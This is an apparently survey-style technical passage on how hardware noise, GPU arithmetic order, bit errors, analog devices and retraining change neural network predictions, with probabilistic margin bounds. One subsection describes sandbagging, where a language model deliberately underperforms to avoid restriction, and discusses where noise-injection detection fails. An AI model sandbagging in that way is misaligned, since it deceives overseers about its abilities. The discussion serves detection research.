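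Yao and colleagues give a confidence of 99.93% at λ = 4, but this applies to a single sum. A result with 4,096 entries could have about three violations on average without contradicting the bound. The measured errors on the two text models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. Tolerances based on measured differences between four types of GPU stopped every attack, even when tripled, and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model. However, these tolerances depend on the hardware and inputs used for calibration.

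### The same model on different GPUs

The order of additions can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. GPUs split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that can depend on the chip, the shape of the matrices, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Two correct runs of the same model on the same input can therefore produce slightly different logits.

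One flipped token can change the rest of a language model's answer. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit at each step, and that token becomes part of the input for the next step. Greedy decoding has no random step, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models in 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, more than 90% of answers to a set of math problems differed between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a harder competition with 30 problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across setups, or just under three problems, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. On the larger set of math problems, the standard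 deviation was 1 point.

Overall accuracy can stay similar even when many individual answers change, as it did for rounded weights. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in bfloat16 and FP16 on the same GPU. For one 3-billion-parameter model, 19 of 100 math answers changed between right and wrong, while accuracy changed by one percentage point.

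Across six models, between 49% and 100% of answers differed between the two formats. In the smallest model, the numerical error that accumulated before the last layer was about the same whether or not a token flipped, but the margins were very different. Just over half of the first flips occurred at exact ties in bfloat16. Recomputing the last layer in FP32 whenever the margin fell below 0.001 raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. This recomputation can't undo errors from earlier layers, and its benefit disappeared at a batch size of 8.

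### From one token to a whole answer

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured margins and noise for three models on three types of GPU. Median margins were wide, between 4 and 19, but about 1% of tokens had margins below 0.1. Switching GPUs changed the margin by a median of 0.063 in bfloat16. At the first token where two bfloat16 answers differed, the median margin was 0.125, which equals the spacing between neighboring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32, a common range for logits.

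To predict flips, Cooper and colleagues assume that the margin and the change in it are independent. Half of the changes go in the harmful direction, so the flip probability per token is

p = ½ × P(margin < |change|).

If margins near zero have density r, this becomes r times the mean absolute change, divided by 2, the formula that also gave flip rates for rounded weights. If tokens flip independently, an answer of L tokens changes somewhere with probability

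1 − (1 − p)^L.

Without that independence, the union bound still limits the probability to Lp. The predictions were fairly accurate. In the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method that had any differences, the median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5.

Suppose r is 0.1 and switching GPUs changes the margin by 0.063 on average. Then p is 0.0032, so each token has about one chance in 300 of flipping. A 300-token answer changes with probability 61%, and a 1,000-token answer with probability 96%. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens, and an answer that long is practically certain to change. With FP32 arithmetic, the median change in the margin was 0.000018. If the average were the same, the 10,000-token answer would change with probability 0.9%.

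More precision makes flips rarer, but there is no noise threshold below which they stop. Reducing the noise tenfold reduces the flip rate only tenfold. The smallest margin among 10,000 tokens would typically be around 0.001, and longer answers contain even smaller ones.

### Noise that repeats

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, studied the noise that arises when a request is processed in a batch instead of alone. For a model with 500 million parameters, the smallest nonzero change in the margin was 0.0625 in bfloat16 and 0.0078 in FP16. The ratio is exactly 8, as expected because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision. In both formats, about half of the changes were zero, because small differences between partial sums often vanish when the result is rounded.

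The noise had heavier tails than a normal variable with the same variance. In bfloat16, its standard deviation was 0.084, and at least one change in 1,000 was 0.375 or larger. If the variance proxy equaled the variance, at most one change in 11,000 could be that large. As with quantized reward models, the measured variance is too small to use as the proxy.

The GPU also repeated its results exactly when the input and batch size were the same, so rerunning a computation does not average the noise away. Batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the GPU added numbers in the same order for all three. A related model showed no batch noise with sequences of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens, about 54% of margins changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16. Someone who tested only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that a system is deterministic.

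### Wider margins or identical arithmetic

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make the model less sensitive by adding a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the gap between the top two logits fell below a target margin. They compared the results on math problems with those of ordinary fine-tuning, counting flips over about 30,000 tokens.

| Target margin | Flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
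| None | 197 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% |

The largest target reduced flips by 35% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The smallest reduced flips by only 10% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

They set the largest target at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise, reasoning that the top logit could fall by that percentile while the runner-up rose by the same amount. But they had measured the change in the gap between the two logits, which already includes both movements, so a gap above the percentile itself would survive 99.9% of the changes. Doubling it may still help in training, because the penalty only discourages small gaps. In a separate test on ordinary text, twice the percentile gave the largest reduction in fragile tokens for a given loss of predictive quality.

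The share of answers that changed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. With the measured flip rates and an average length of about 120 tokens, the formula for whole answers gives 54% and 39%. The same 35% reduction in the flip rate would make little difference for long answers. In the earlier bfloat16 example, it would lower the chance of a change from 96% to 87% at 1,000 tokens and leave it near 100% at 10,000.

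Training also did not change the noise. The median margin at the remaining flips was 0.125 with every target. Training widened narrow margins but shrank the widest ones, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

Removing the differences between machines works better. Cooper and colleagues replaced the kernels (the GPU programs that carry out individual operations) for a model's linear layers. The new kernels use FP32 arithmetic and add numbers in an order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. In every test, the linear layers then produced identical bits on all three types of GPU.

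With ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With the new kernels, no answers differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one answer in about 1,300 changed. Cooper and colleagues traced this change to the attention operation, which they had not replaced. The differences were tiny, but at one token the top two logits were exactly tied on one GPU and 0.0000038 apart on the others.

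The new kernels ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues that also computes in FP32 but does not fix the order of additions. They give up some speed because they avoid the GPU's fastest matrix units, whose rounding differs between chip generations. If every operation used a fixed order, D_j between two machines would be zero, and both machines would resolve even a tie the same way. They would still make rounding errors, so their shared answer could differ from the result of exact arithmetic.

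## Bit errors and analog devices: guarantees from sampled noise

Arithmetic errors arise even when the weights in memory are exact. Some hardware also stores the weights unreliably, usually to save energy. Digital memory does this when its voltage is too low, and analog devices do it because they hold each weight as a physical quantity.

### Memory at low voltage

Lowering the voltage of a chip's memory saves energy, but below a certain level some memory cells return the wrong bit, and their number grows exponentially as the voltage falls. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) estimate that a network that tolerates errors in 1% of its bits could use about 30% less memory energy. Common error-correcting codes can't repair two wrong bits in the same 64-bit word, and at an error rate of 1%, 13.5% of words have at least two.

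The noise model flips each stored bit independently with probability p. The randomness comes from manufacturing, which leaves each chip with its own fixed pattern of faulty cells. The probability that a prediction flips is therefore the fraction of chips on which it flips. Rerunning the same chip repeats the same bit errors, except where a faulty cell fails only some of the time.

A weight w between −1 and 1 can be stored as an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255. Flipping the top bit then moves the weight by about 1, and flipping the lowest bit moves it by about 0.008. The noise is bounded because bit flips can't move the weight outside the interval.

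Bit errors add noise with mean −2pw to a weight w, because each bit flips with probability p and flipping all eight bits turns w into −w. At p = 1%, every weight shrinks by 2% on average. In a last layer without bias terms, this average shrinkage multiplies all logits by 0.98 and leaves their order unchanged, so the mean shift b is 2% of the pairwise margin.

The variance of the change is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared moves from flipping each of the eight bits, or 0.0099 × 1.34 = 0.0133. The top bit contributes three quarters of it. The standard deviation is 0.115, about 50 times that of the error from rounding the weight to 8 bits.

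### Bernstein's inequality

The weight can fall anywhere in an interval of width 2, so Hoeffding's lemma gives a variance proxy of 1, which is 75 times the true variance. The lemma's bound must also hold for a weight that equals −1 half of the time and 1 the other half, while the actual weight usually doesn't move. Even the smallest valid proxy is between 8 and 11 times the true variance.

Bernstein's inequality uses both the range and the variance. Suppose a sum consists of independent terms with mean zero, the sum has variance V, and no term is ever larger than a in absolute value. Then

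P(sum ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2V + 2at/3)).

When t is small compared with V/a, the second part of the denominator is negligible, and the bound is close to a sub-Gaussian one with variance proxy V. For very large t, the bound decays only as exp(−3t/(2a)), because a few large terms could account for the whole deviation.

The example layer has 4,096 features of size 1, 1,000 classes and a failure probability of one in a million. Each bit is a separate term, so a is about 1, and the difference between two logits has variance 109. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to whole weights, requires a margin of 583. Bernstein's inequality requires 74, slightly more than the 67 from a sub-Gaussian bound with the true variance. The 2% shrinkage raises the Bernstein margin to 76.

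These margins are large because a flipped bit can move a weight across half of its range. If the layer's weights lie between −0.16 and 0.16 and the eight bits cover only that interval, every figure shrinks to 16% of its value, and the margin from Bernstein's inequality is 12. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, with 0.05% of bits flipped, a network misclassified 86% of images when all its layers shared one range and 5.5% when each layer had its own.

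Stutz and colleagues limit the size of the weights during training. Scaling down all the weights along with their range would not help, because the margins would shrink by the same factor. With the limit in place, the training loss still decreases as the differences between logits grow, so the network needs many weights of moderate size to produce large differences. With 1% bit flips, limiting weights to between −0.05 and 0.05 lowered the average error from 32.1% to 7.2%, while the error without flips rose from 4.3% to 5.4%.

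One of their experiments supports the margin explanation. Label smoothing is a training method that stops rewarding a network for very large logit differences. Adding it to a network with a looser weight limit of 0.15 raised the error at a 1% bit-flip rate from 13.1% to 29.4%.

### Flips on real chips

The weakest assumption in the noise model is that errors are independent. Stutz and colleagues measured the patterns of faulty cells in three chips and tested networks on them.

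| Source of flips | Flip rate | Error, no weight limit | Error, weights limited to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | 0.5% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Independent flips | 1% | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Chip 1 | 0.86% | 23.6% | 7.2% |
| Chip 2 | about 1% | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| Chip 3 | about 0.5% | 80.5% | 11.9% |

Chip 1 behaves as the model predicts. Chips 2 and 3 do far more damage at similar flip rates. Their faults line up along memory columns and turn 0 into 1 much more often than 1 into 0.

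Bit errors that are both correlated and biased do more harm than errors with only one of these properties. Suppose each row of memory holds 16 weights, so that one class's 4,096 weights fill 256 rows. If a column of top bits always reads 1, about half of its 256 weights rise by 1. If every feature is +1, the logit then rises by about 128, compared with a standard deviation of 7.4 under independent flips. If the column instead reversed every bit, about half of the weights would rise and half would fall, and most of the change would cancel.

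A bias towards 1 that is uniform across cells is less harmful in the last layer. If stored zeros flip with probability 0.8% and stored ones with probability 0.2%, every weight shrinks slightly and gains 0.006 on average. The gain raises all logits by the same amount, so it cancels in D_j. In earlier layers it raises the inputs to the ReLUs, and the effect is not guaranteed to cancel.

The noise must also be independent of the weights, but training can make the weights depend on the noise. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern that flipped 2.5% of bits. Its error was 7.9% with that pattern but 14.1% at a higher voltage, where only 1% of bits flipped, all of which were also flipped in the training pattern. The error rose because the network had come to depend on the flips that were now missing.

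A network can survive far more random bit flips than flips chosen by an attacker. At a random bit error rate of 1%, a network with 5.5 million weights has about 440,000 flipped bits. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can push the error above 90% with at most 320 flips. Special training reduced this error to 26%.

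### Weights as electrical conductances

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the conductance of a device. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the currents through a column of devices add up to a weighted sum. This avoids moving weights between memory and processor, but no device holds exactly the intended value.

In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) model the error as a normal variable with mean zero. Its standard deviation depends on the target value and is typically 3.8% of the largest weight. This noise is unbounded, but the linear-layer bound still applies if the errors are independent.

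The mean of the noise drifts away from zero because conductance falls after programming, on average in proportion to t^(−0.06) at time t. Relative to its value at 25 seconds, a device's conductance is about 20% lower after 1,000 seconds and 39% lower after a day. A uniform loss in the last layer would change no prediction, but in a deep network the losses compound. Joshi and colleagues programmed a 32-layer network's 361,722 weights into real devices and ran the rest of the computation in software. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 started at 93.75% and, without correction, would fall to 10%, the level of guessing, within about 1,000 seconds.

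Because most of the loss is common to all devices, one correction factor per layer kept accuracy above 92.6% for a day. The factor cannot correct for devices drifting at different speeds. Regularly updating the statistics the network uses to normalize its features raised that figure to 93.5%.

### Log-normal noise

A different noise model is common for resistive memory. *CorrectNet* (Eldebiky, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each weight by e^θ, where the θ are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The multiplier is log-normal with mean e^(σ²/2), which is above 1, so weights grow on average, by 13% when σ = 0.5. In a last layer, this growth widens the average margin.

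The multiplier is also not sub-Gaussian, because for any positive λ, exp(λe^θ) grows faster with θ than the normal density falls. Only the upper tail is heavy, since a multiplier can't go below zero. But D_j contains weights whose growth lowers the margin, so the margin can still have a heavy lower tail.

When σ is small, a cutoff and Bernstein's inequality solve most of this problem. If all weights in the example layer have size 0.05 and σ is 0.1, each weight error has a standard deviation of 0.005, as in the earlier Gaussian example. Every multiplier in the layer then lies between 0.48 and 2.10, except with probability 0.5 in a million. Bernstein's inequality, with the other half of the allowed failure probability, requires a margin of 3.4, compared with 2.91 for Gaussian noise and about 14,300 from Cantelli's inequality. Hoeffding's lemma with the same cutoff requires 24. At σ = 0.5 the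 heavy tail has a larger effect, and the required margin is 37, compared with 18 for Gaussian noise of equal variance.

Eldebiky and colleagues use a more informal cutoff, treating the mean plus three standard deviations as a limit on each multiplier. They train the network so that no layer amplifies errors if the limit holds. For σ = 0.5, about 1.5% of multipliers exceed the limit, more than ten times the share for a normal variable.

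Limiting the multipliers also doesn't limit a layer's spectral norm in the way the paper assumes. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm 1.41. Multiplying only the −1 by nearly zero raises the norm to 1.62, although no multiplier exceeds 1. In practice, the method combined with small digital correction layers still brought networks whose accuracy had fallen as low as 1.69% back to more than 95% of their original accuracy.

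### Analog language models in 2026

Recent work applies the Gaussian model to language models with billions of weights. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Its noise formula comes from measurements on a 64-core analog chip. As a percentage of the largest weight in the column, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.4% for a weight of zero, about 5% for a weight half the maximum, and 12% for the maximum.

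The paper simulates this noise in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, and averages accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Parts in digital hardware | Share of weights | Measured noise | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.1% | 58.5% | 49.7% |
| Attention and output layer | 5.4% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| These and a quarter of the experts | 28.7% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 59.6% |

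Without noise, accuracy is 63.2%. The parts that process every token are far more sensitive to noise than the experts, so they stay digital, as do the experts with the largest weight vectors. The paper estimates that the second arrangement in the table processes about 12 times as many tokens per unit of energy as a fully digital system. A fully analog system would process over 2,000 times as many, but at less than a fifth of the fully digital system's speed.

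This division suits margin bounds poorly because it removes the noise from the output layer, where the bounds work best, and leaves it in the earlier layers.

### Measuring instead of bounding

A more direct approach is to draw the noise many times and count the errors. Stutz and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Take n test images and l random error patterns, run every image with every pattern, and compute the average error. With probability at least 1 − d,

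true error ≤ measured error + √(ln((n + 1)/d)/n)·(1 + √(n/l)).

The true error is the error rate averaged over all images from the same source and all patterns from the same noise distribution. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality twice. The first use shows that, for each test image, the share of sampled patterns that cause an error is close to the true probability of an error, with a union bound to cover all n images. The second shows that the average of these probabilities over the test images is close to the average over all images.

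For 10,000 images, a million patterns and 99% confidence, the added term is 4.1 percentage points. With 100,000 images it would be 1.7 points, so the number of images is the main constraint. Average errors were nearly the same with a million patterns as with the 50 that Stutz and colleagues used elsewhere. For the network without a weight limit, the average error was 31.97% with a million patterns and 32.05% with 50.

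The 4.1 points can be reduced to a total of 1.8 without more data. The union bound covers each image individually, which is unnecessary for bounding the average. If we average over the images first, we have a million independent measurements, one per pattern, and can apply Hoeffding's inequality in its usual form.

This guarantee does not require a margin, zero-mean noise or independence between the bits within a pattern. It covers both column faults and scattered ones, provided that the test patterns come from the same distribution as the chips' patterns. That condition is hard to meet with simulated noise, as chips 2 and 3 show. The proposition is about classification errors, but it also applies to prediction agreement if each true label is replaced with the undisturbed network's prediction.

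It is also an average over chips. Without a weight limit, the error's standard deviation across patterns was 6.35 points, so many chips would be much worse than the average. With weights limited to 0.05, it was 0.2 points.

### The price of a small failure probability

Suppose that n independent draws of the noise never flip the prediction for a given input. If each draw had probability p of flipping it, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Excluding values of p that make this less than 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. After 3,000 draws without a flip, the limit is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million draws without a flip, each of which requires running the network with new weights.

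Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for such small probabilities because it allows for as much variance as a fair coin has, and an event that almost never happens has almost none. After 3,000 draws without a flip, it gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the flip probability, and lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion draws without a flip.

A margin bound can put the probability of a flipped prediction below one in a million, or one in a trillion, with a single run of the network and a short calculation. But that figure depends entirely on the assumed tail of the noise. If one chip in 100,000 has a column fault that flips the prediction, 3,000 draws will miss it with probability 97%. The draws would then support a correct upper bound of 0.1% on the flip probability, but a sub-Gaussian bound fitted to their variance could wrongly give one in a billion.

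### Combining samples and inequalities

The margin theorem in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* uses quantities that can be estimated from samples of the noise. In that paper, the noise consists of harmless changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or different formatting. For each prompt, the method samples changed versions and records how far the margin moves. It estimates the mean movement u, the variance v and a limit c on the size of the movement.

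In the simplest case, the certificate for a failure probability d requires the margin to exceed −u plus the smaller of

c·√(2k) and g + √(g² + 2kv), where k = ln(1/d) and g = 2ck/3.

The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the second from Bernstein's.

At d = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the first term is 2.15c and the second is at least 3.07c. Since u is at most c, the certificate always requires a margin of at least 1.15c. But if the margin never moves by more than c, any margin above c is safe without a concentration inequality, so the certificate is stricter than the worst-case condition.

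The loss occurs because the method treats the whole movement of the margin as one bounded quantity, which leaves no separate terms to cancel one another. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are useful for sums of many independent terms, where the limit on each term is tiny compared with the largest possible sum.

The paper also tests Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the measured variance and certifies more examples. For the language model Qwen-3-8B under formatting changes, Chebyshev's inequality certified 9.4% of examples and Hoeffding's certified none. Fitting a correction that predicts each logit's average shift and subtracts it raised these figures to 55.7% for Chebyshev and 27.4% for Hoeffding. Evidently, the mean shift had kept many examples from being certified, and removing it required no retraining.

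The method could work for weight noise if the sampled noise has the same distribution as the noise on the actual devices and the device noise does not depend on the input. The margin should also be the plain difference between two logits. The paper divides this difference by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, and weight noise would change that distance. To guarantee that the noisy model agrees with the undisturbed model, rather than that it is correct, the margin must be measured from the logit of the class that the undisturbed model chose.

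The limit c needs the most care, because Gaussian noise has no limit and one estimated from samples can be exceeded. After 100 draws, the next draw falls outside the sampled range about 2% of the time, which counts toward the failure probability. Guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million this way would therefore take millions of draws. For a noisy last layer, it is better to take each weight's limit from the device's specification, add up the variances, and apply Bernstein's inequality to the individual errors.

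### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Weight noise can also be used to examine a model. A language model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, for instance because good results would lead its developers to restrict it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) proposed testing for this by adding Gaussian noise of increasing size to the weights and measuring accuracy. Noise makes an ordinary model less accurate, but it sometimes improved models instructed to underperform, presumably because it disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the underlying ability.

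Suppose a sandbagging model answers 20% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Noise changes a tenth of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and half of the changed wrong answers become right. Accuracy rises from 20% to 30%, although only 74% of answers match the noise-free model's. Guaranteeing that noise leaves this model's predictions unchanged would therefore guarantee that it keeps sandbagging.

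A rise in accuracy under noise is evidence of hidden ability only if accuracy ends up clearly above the level of guessing. With four options per question, strong noise makes the answers nearly random and moves accuracy toward 25%, so a model that scores 5% will improve even if the noise has destroyed everything it had learned.

If a model's accuracy only falls under noise, the result is even less conclusive, because the model could still be sandbagging. If its wrong answers have wide logit margins, moderate noise won't flip them. If the underperformance and the ability depend on the same weights, noise may damage both.

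## Retrained and fine-tuned models: assuming randomness in the outputs

A bank rejects a loan application and tells the applicant that it would have approved the application with $10,000 more income. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input (the counterfactual) that would get a different decision. But the bank may retrain its model while the applicant works to raise their income, and the new model may reject the application even with the extra $10,000.

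Small independent weight noise describes retraining poorly. Reordering a network's hidden units along with their weights changes most entries of its weight matrices but none of its outputs, so two training runs can end up with very different weights and similar predictions. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) reports that, for small networks on two medical datasets, a brief update on new data moved no weight by more than 0.01, while the largest weight difference between independently trained networks was between 0.62 and 0.96. Yet across four datasets, retraining from new random starting weights changed only 4.6% of test predictions on average.

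In *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in tests on four datasets. They took counterfactuals with a worst-case guarantee for weight changes up to a set limit, then retrained each model on twice the data. The weights moved by 2 to 26 times the limit, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the retrained models still classified every counterfactual as approved.

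### Conditions on the outputs

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore put their assumptions on the outputs. Let f(x) be the original model's approval probability for input x, and F(x) the retrained model's, where F is random. Both models approve at 0.5 or above. A naturally-occurring model change meets three conditions:

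- For every input x, the mean of F(x) over retraining is f(x).
- Every possible F is γ-Lipschitz in the input. The original f has its own constant, γ_0, which is at most γ.
- For inputs that resemble the data, the variance of F(x) is at most a small constant ν.

These conditions already give a margin bound. The margin is f(x) − 0.5, the deviation F(x) − f(x) has mean zero, and Cantelli's inequality gives

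P(F(x) < 0.5) ≤ ν/(ν + (f(x) − 0.5)²).

If retraining changes the approval probability with a standard deviation of 0.05, a counterfactual with f(x) = 0.7 fails at most 5.9% of the time. If the change were sub-Gaussian with variance proxy ν = 0.05², the bound would fall to 0.03%, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Because F(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives only a proxy of 1/4, which yields a bound of 92%, too high to be useful.

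Estimating ν takes many retrained models. Hamman and colleagues wanted a score that needs only the original one.

### A score from random neighbors

Draw k neighbors x_1, …, x_k of the counterfactual x by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. The stability of x is

R = average over i of (f(x_i) − γ||x − x_i||).

It is high when the original model approves of the whole neighborhood. The theorem needs one more condition, that for every possible F, the average of F over the neighborhood differs from the average of f by less than some ε'. Then, for any ε > 2ε',

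P(F(x) ≥ R − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/(8(γ + γ_0)²σ²)).

If R is at least 0.5 + ε, the retrained model approves x with at least this probability, so R − 0.5 takes the place of the margin.

The proof starts from the Lipschitz condition, F(x) ≥ F(x_i) − γ||x − x_i|| for every neighbor x_i. Averaging over the k neighbors gives F(x) ≥ R − Z, where Z is the average of f(x_i) − F(x_i). For a fixed F, Z is a Lipschitz function of the neighbors' normal noise, with constant (γ + γ_0)/√k. Gaussian concentration, used earlier for noise in deep networks, then bounds the probability that Z exceeds its mean by t at exp(−kt²/(2(γ + γ_0)²σ²)). The mean is below ε', so setting t = ε − ε' also bounds the probability that Z exceeds ε. Since ε > 2ε', t is larger than ε/2, and this probability is at most exp(−kε²/(8(γ + γ_0)²σ²)).

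The average over sampled neighbors concentrates, not the output of the retrained model. The theorem takes its probability over both the neighbors and F, but the bound on Z holds for each F separately. The worst-case condition with ε' accounts for all the randomness of retraining, and the proof does not use the variance ν.

Using more neighbors can therefore make the stated failure probability arbitrarily small without adding any information about retraining. With 1,000 neighbors, σ = 0.1, both Lipschitz constants at 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that probability is exp(−125). The result depends heavily on the extra condition. As σ shrinks to zero, R approaches f(x) and ε' becomes a limit on how far retraining can move the output at x itself, so the condition already assumes the theorem's conclusion that the output changes little.

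A wider neighborhood helps if retrained models disagree with the original at single points but agree on average nearby. However, it also increases the distance penalty. HELOC, a dataset of home credit applications, has 40 features, each scaled to between 0 and 1 in the experiments. With σ = 0.1, a typical neighbor is 0.63 away from x, so R is at most about 1 − 0.63γ. At this σ, the theorem can't certify any approval on HELOC unless γ is below 0.8.

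### Dropping the Lipschitz constant

Since γ is often unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace γ||x − x_i|| with |f(x) − f(x_i)| in practice. The relaxed score simplifies to

f(x) − 2 × (average of max(0, f(x) − f(x_i))).

The relaxed score is the model's confidence minus twice the average amount by which neighbors fall short of that confidence. If f(x) is 0.9, and half the neighbors score 0.9 and the other half 0.6, the relaxed score is 0.6. The relaxed score is never below R, so a counterfactual can pass the relaxed test and fail the original one, and the theorem no longer applies.

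Their algorithm T-Rex:I starts from the closest counterfactual and moves it to increase the relaxed score until the score passes a threshold. To test it, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on each dataset, then 50 more from new random starting weights. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, with the average Euclidean distance from the original input in brackets. Stable Neighbor Search is an earlier method based on local Lipschitz constants.

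| Dataset | Closest counterfactual | T-Rex:I | Stable Neighbor Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 13.5% (0.11) | 98.5% (0.29) | 97.9% (0.31) |
| German Credit | 26.6% (0.48) | 99.2% (1.20) | 99.9% (1.44) |
| Fetal heart recordings | 19.7% (0.08) | 100% (0.42) | 100% (1.07) |
| Taiwanese Credit | 21.1% (2.84) | 96.8% (3.06) | 96.7% (3.10) |
| Adult (income) | 50.0% (0.18) | 98.2% (0.24) | 97.9% (0.37) |

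Also removing a random 1% of the training data made almost no difference. ROAR, which optimizes against the worst bounded change to the model, reached 86% to 99% validity on the first three datasets, but at larger distances than either of the other methods. A version of T-Rex that recommends only real data points raised validity on HELOC from 51% to 84%.

Hamman and colleagues chose the threshold to give high validity, so the distances are the more informative comparison. The distances also weaken the case for using neighbors at all. On German Credit with a threshold of 0.7, the relaxed score gave 67.0% validity at a distance of 0.76, while testing f(x) alone gave 42.8% at 0.63. The counterfactuals moved farther under the relaxed score because it can't exceed f(x), which makes the same threshold a stricter test. Raising the threshold on f(x) to 0.9 gave 71.0% validity at the same distance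 of 0.76.

### Fine-tuned language models

The case for neighbors is stronger in language models. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake et al., 2025) studies models that classify table rows written as sentences, such as "The age is 42." Fine-tuning multiplicity means that equally accurate models fine-tuned from the same starting point disagree on individual inputs.

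Researchers fine-tuned the language model T0 on 64, 128 or 512 examples from each of six datasets, 40 times per setting with different random seeds, and compared versions whose accuracy differed by at most two percentage points. On average, a pair of versions disagreed on 2% to 11% of inputs. At least two versions disagreed on 6% to 29% of inputs.

Such conflicts can occur even when a model's confidence is high. When Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on artificial data with two features, its predictions had noisy patches even deep inside regions where it should have been certain. The patches appeared in different places for each random seed, so an input that one version classifies with high confidence can fall inside a patch in another.

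Local stability, S, is the relaxed score applied to the predicted class. The neighbors lie within a radius σ of the input's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. This time the relaxed score has its own theorem. Let g(x) be the mean output over fine-tuned versions. The theorem assumes that, within the neighborhood, the average gap between F and g is at most α, the average gap between their gradients is at most t, and their second derivatives are at most L. With ε' equal to 2(α + tσ) plus a term of order Lσ², it states that for any ε > ε',

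P(g(x) ≥ S − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32).

Each neighbor's contribution to the score lies between −1 and 1, so the difference between the contributions computed from F and from g lies between −2 and 2. Hoeffding's inequality over the k neighbors gives an exponent of −kt²/8, where t is now the deviation from the mean, and splitting ε as before changes the 8 to 32. The concentration again comes only from the neighbors, and α, t and L must hold for every version.

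The guarantee is too weak for the experiments, which use 30 neighbors. With ε = 0.3, it allows a failure probability of 92%. A failure probability of 5% with ε = 0.1 would require about 9,600 neighbors. The guarantee also applies to the average output across versions rather than to any single version. If the average output is 0.8 in a two-class problem, up to 40% of versions could still choose the other class. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the bound directly, because ε' is unknown.

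Local stability ranks inputs fairly well by how much versions of a model disagree on them. In 14 of the 18 combinations of dataset and training size with T0, its rank correlation with disagreement was higher than that of confidence. With 128 examples, the correlation was 0.96 on Adult, compared with 0.62 for confidence, and 0.91 on a dataset of car evaluations, compared with 0.26. With 512 examples on the car data, however, confidence had the higher correlation, at 0.94 compared with 0.59 for stability. Computing stability on Adult took 24 minutes, including training one model, while fine-tuning and running 100 versions took about nine hours.

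On a dataset of 100,000 hospital stays, Hamman and colleagues report that 20% of predictions had confidence of at least 0.75 but stability below 0.75. This figure should be treated with caution because they also report that 22% had stability of at least 0.75 but confidence below 0.75. That is impossible under their definition, since the stability S can never exceed the confidence f(x).

### Broader changes and targeted ones

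In *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Xu and Wu (2024) object that the condition on the mean is strict and hard to verify, and that the condition with ε' is unnatural. Their replacement uses D, the root-mean-square difference between the two models f and F over the data distribution. In a generally-occurring model change, D has mean at most δ and is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy s², and the models are Lipschitz as before.

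The sub-Gaussian condition has to apply to D minus its mean, as it does in the proof. Xu and Wu state it for D itself, which would force the mean of D to be zero. Because D is never negative, the retrained model would then have to match the original on essentially all the data.

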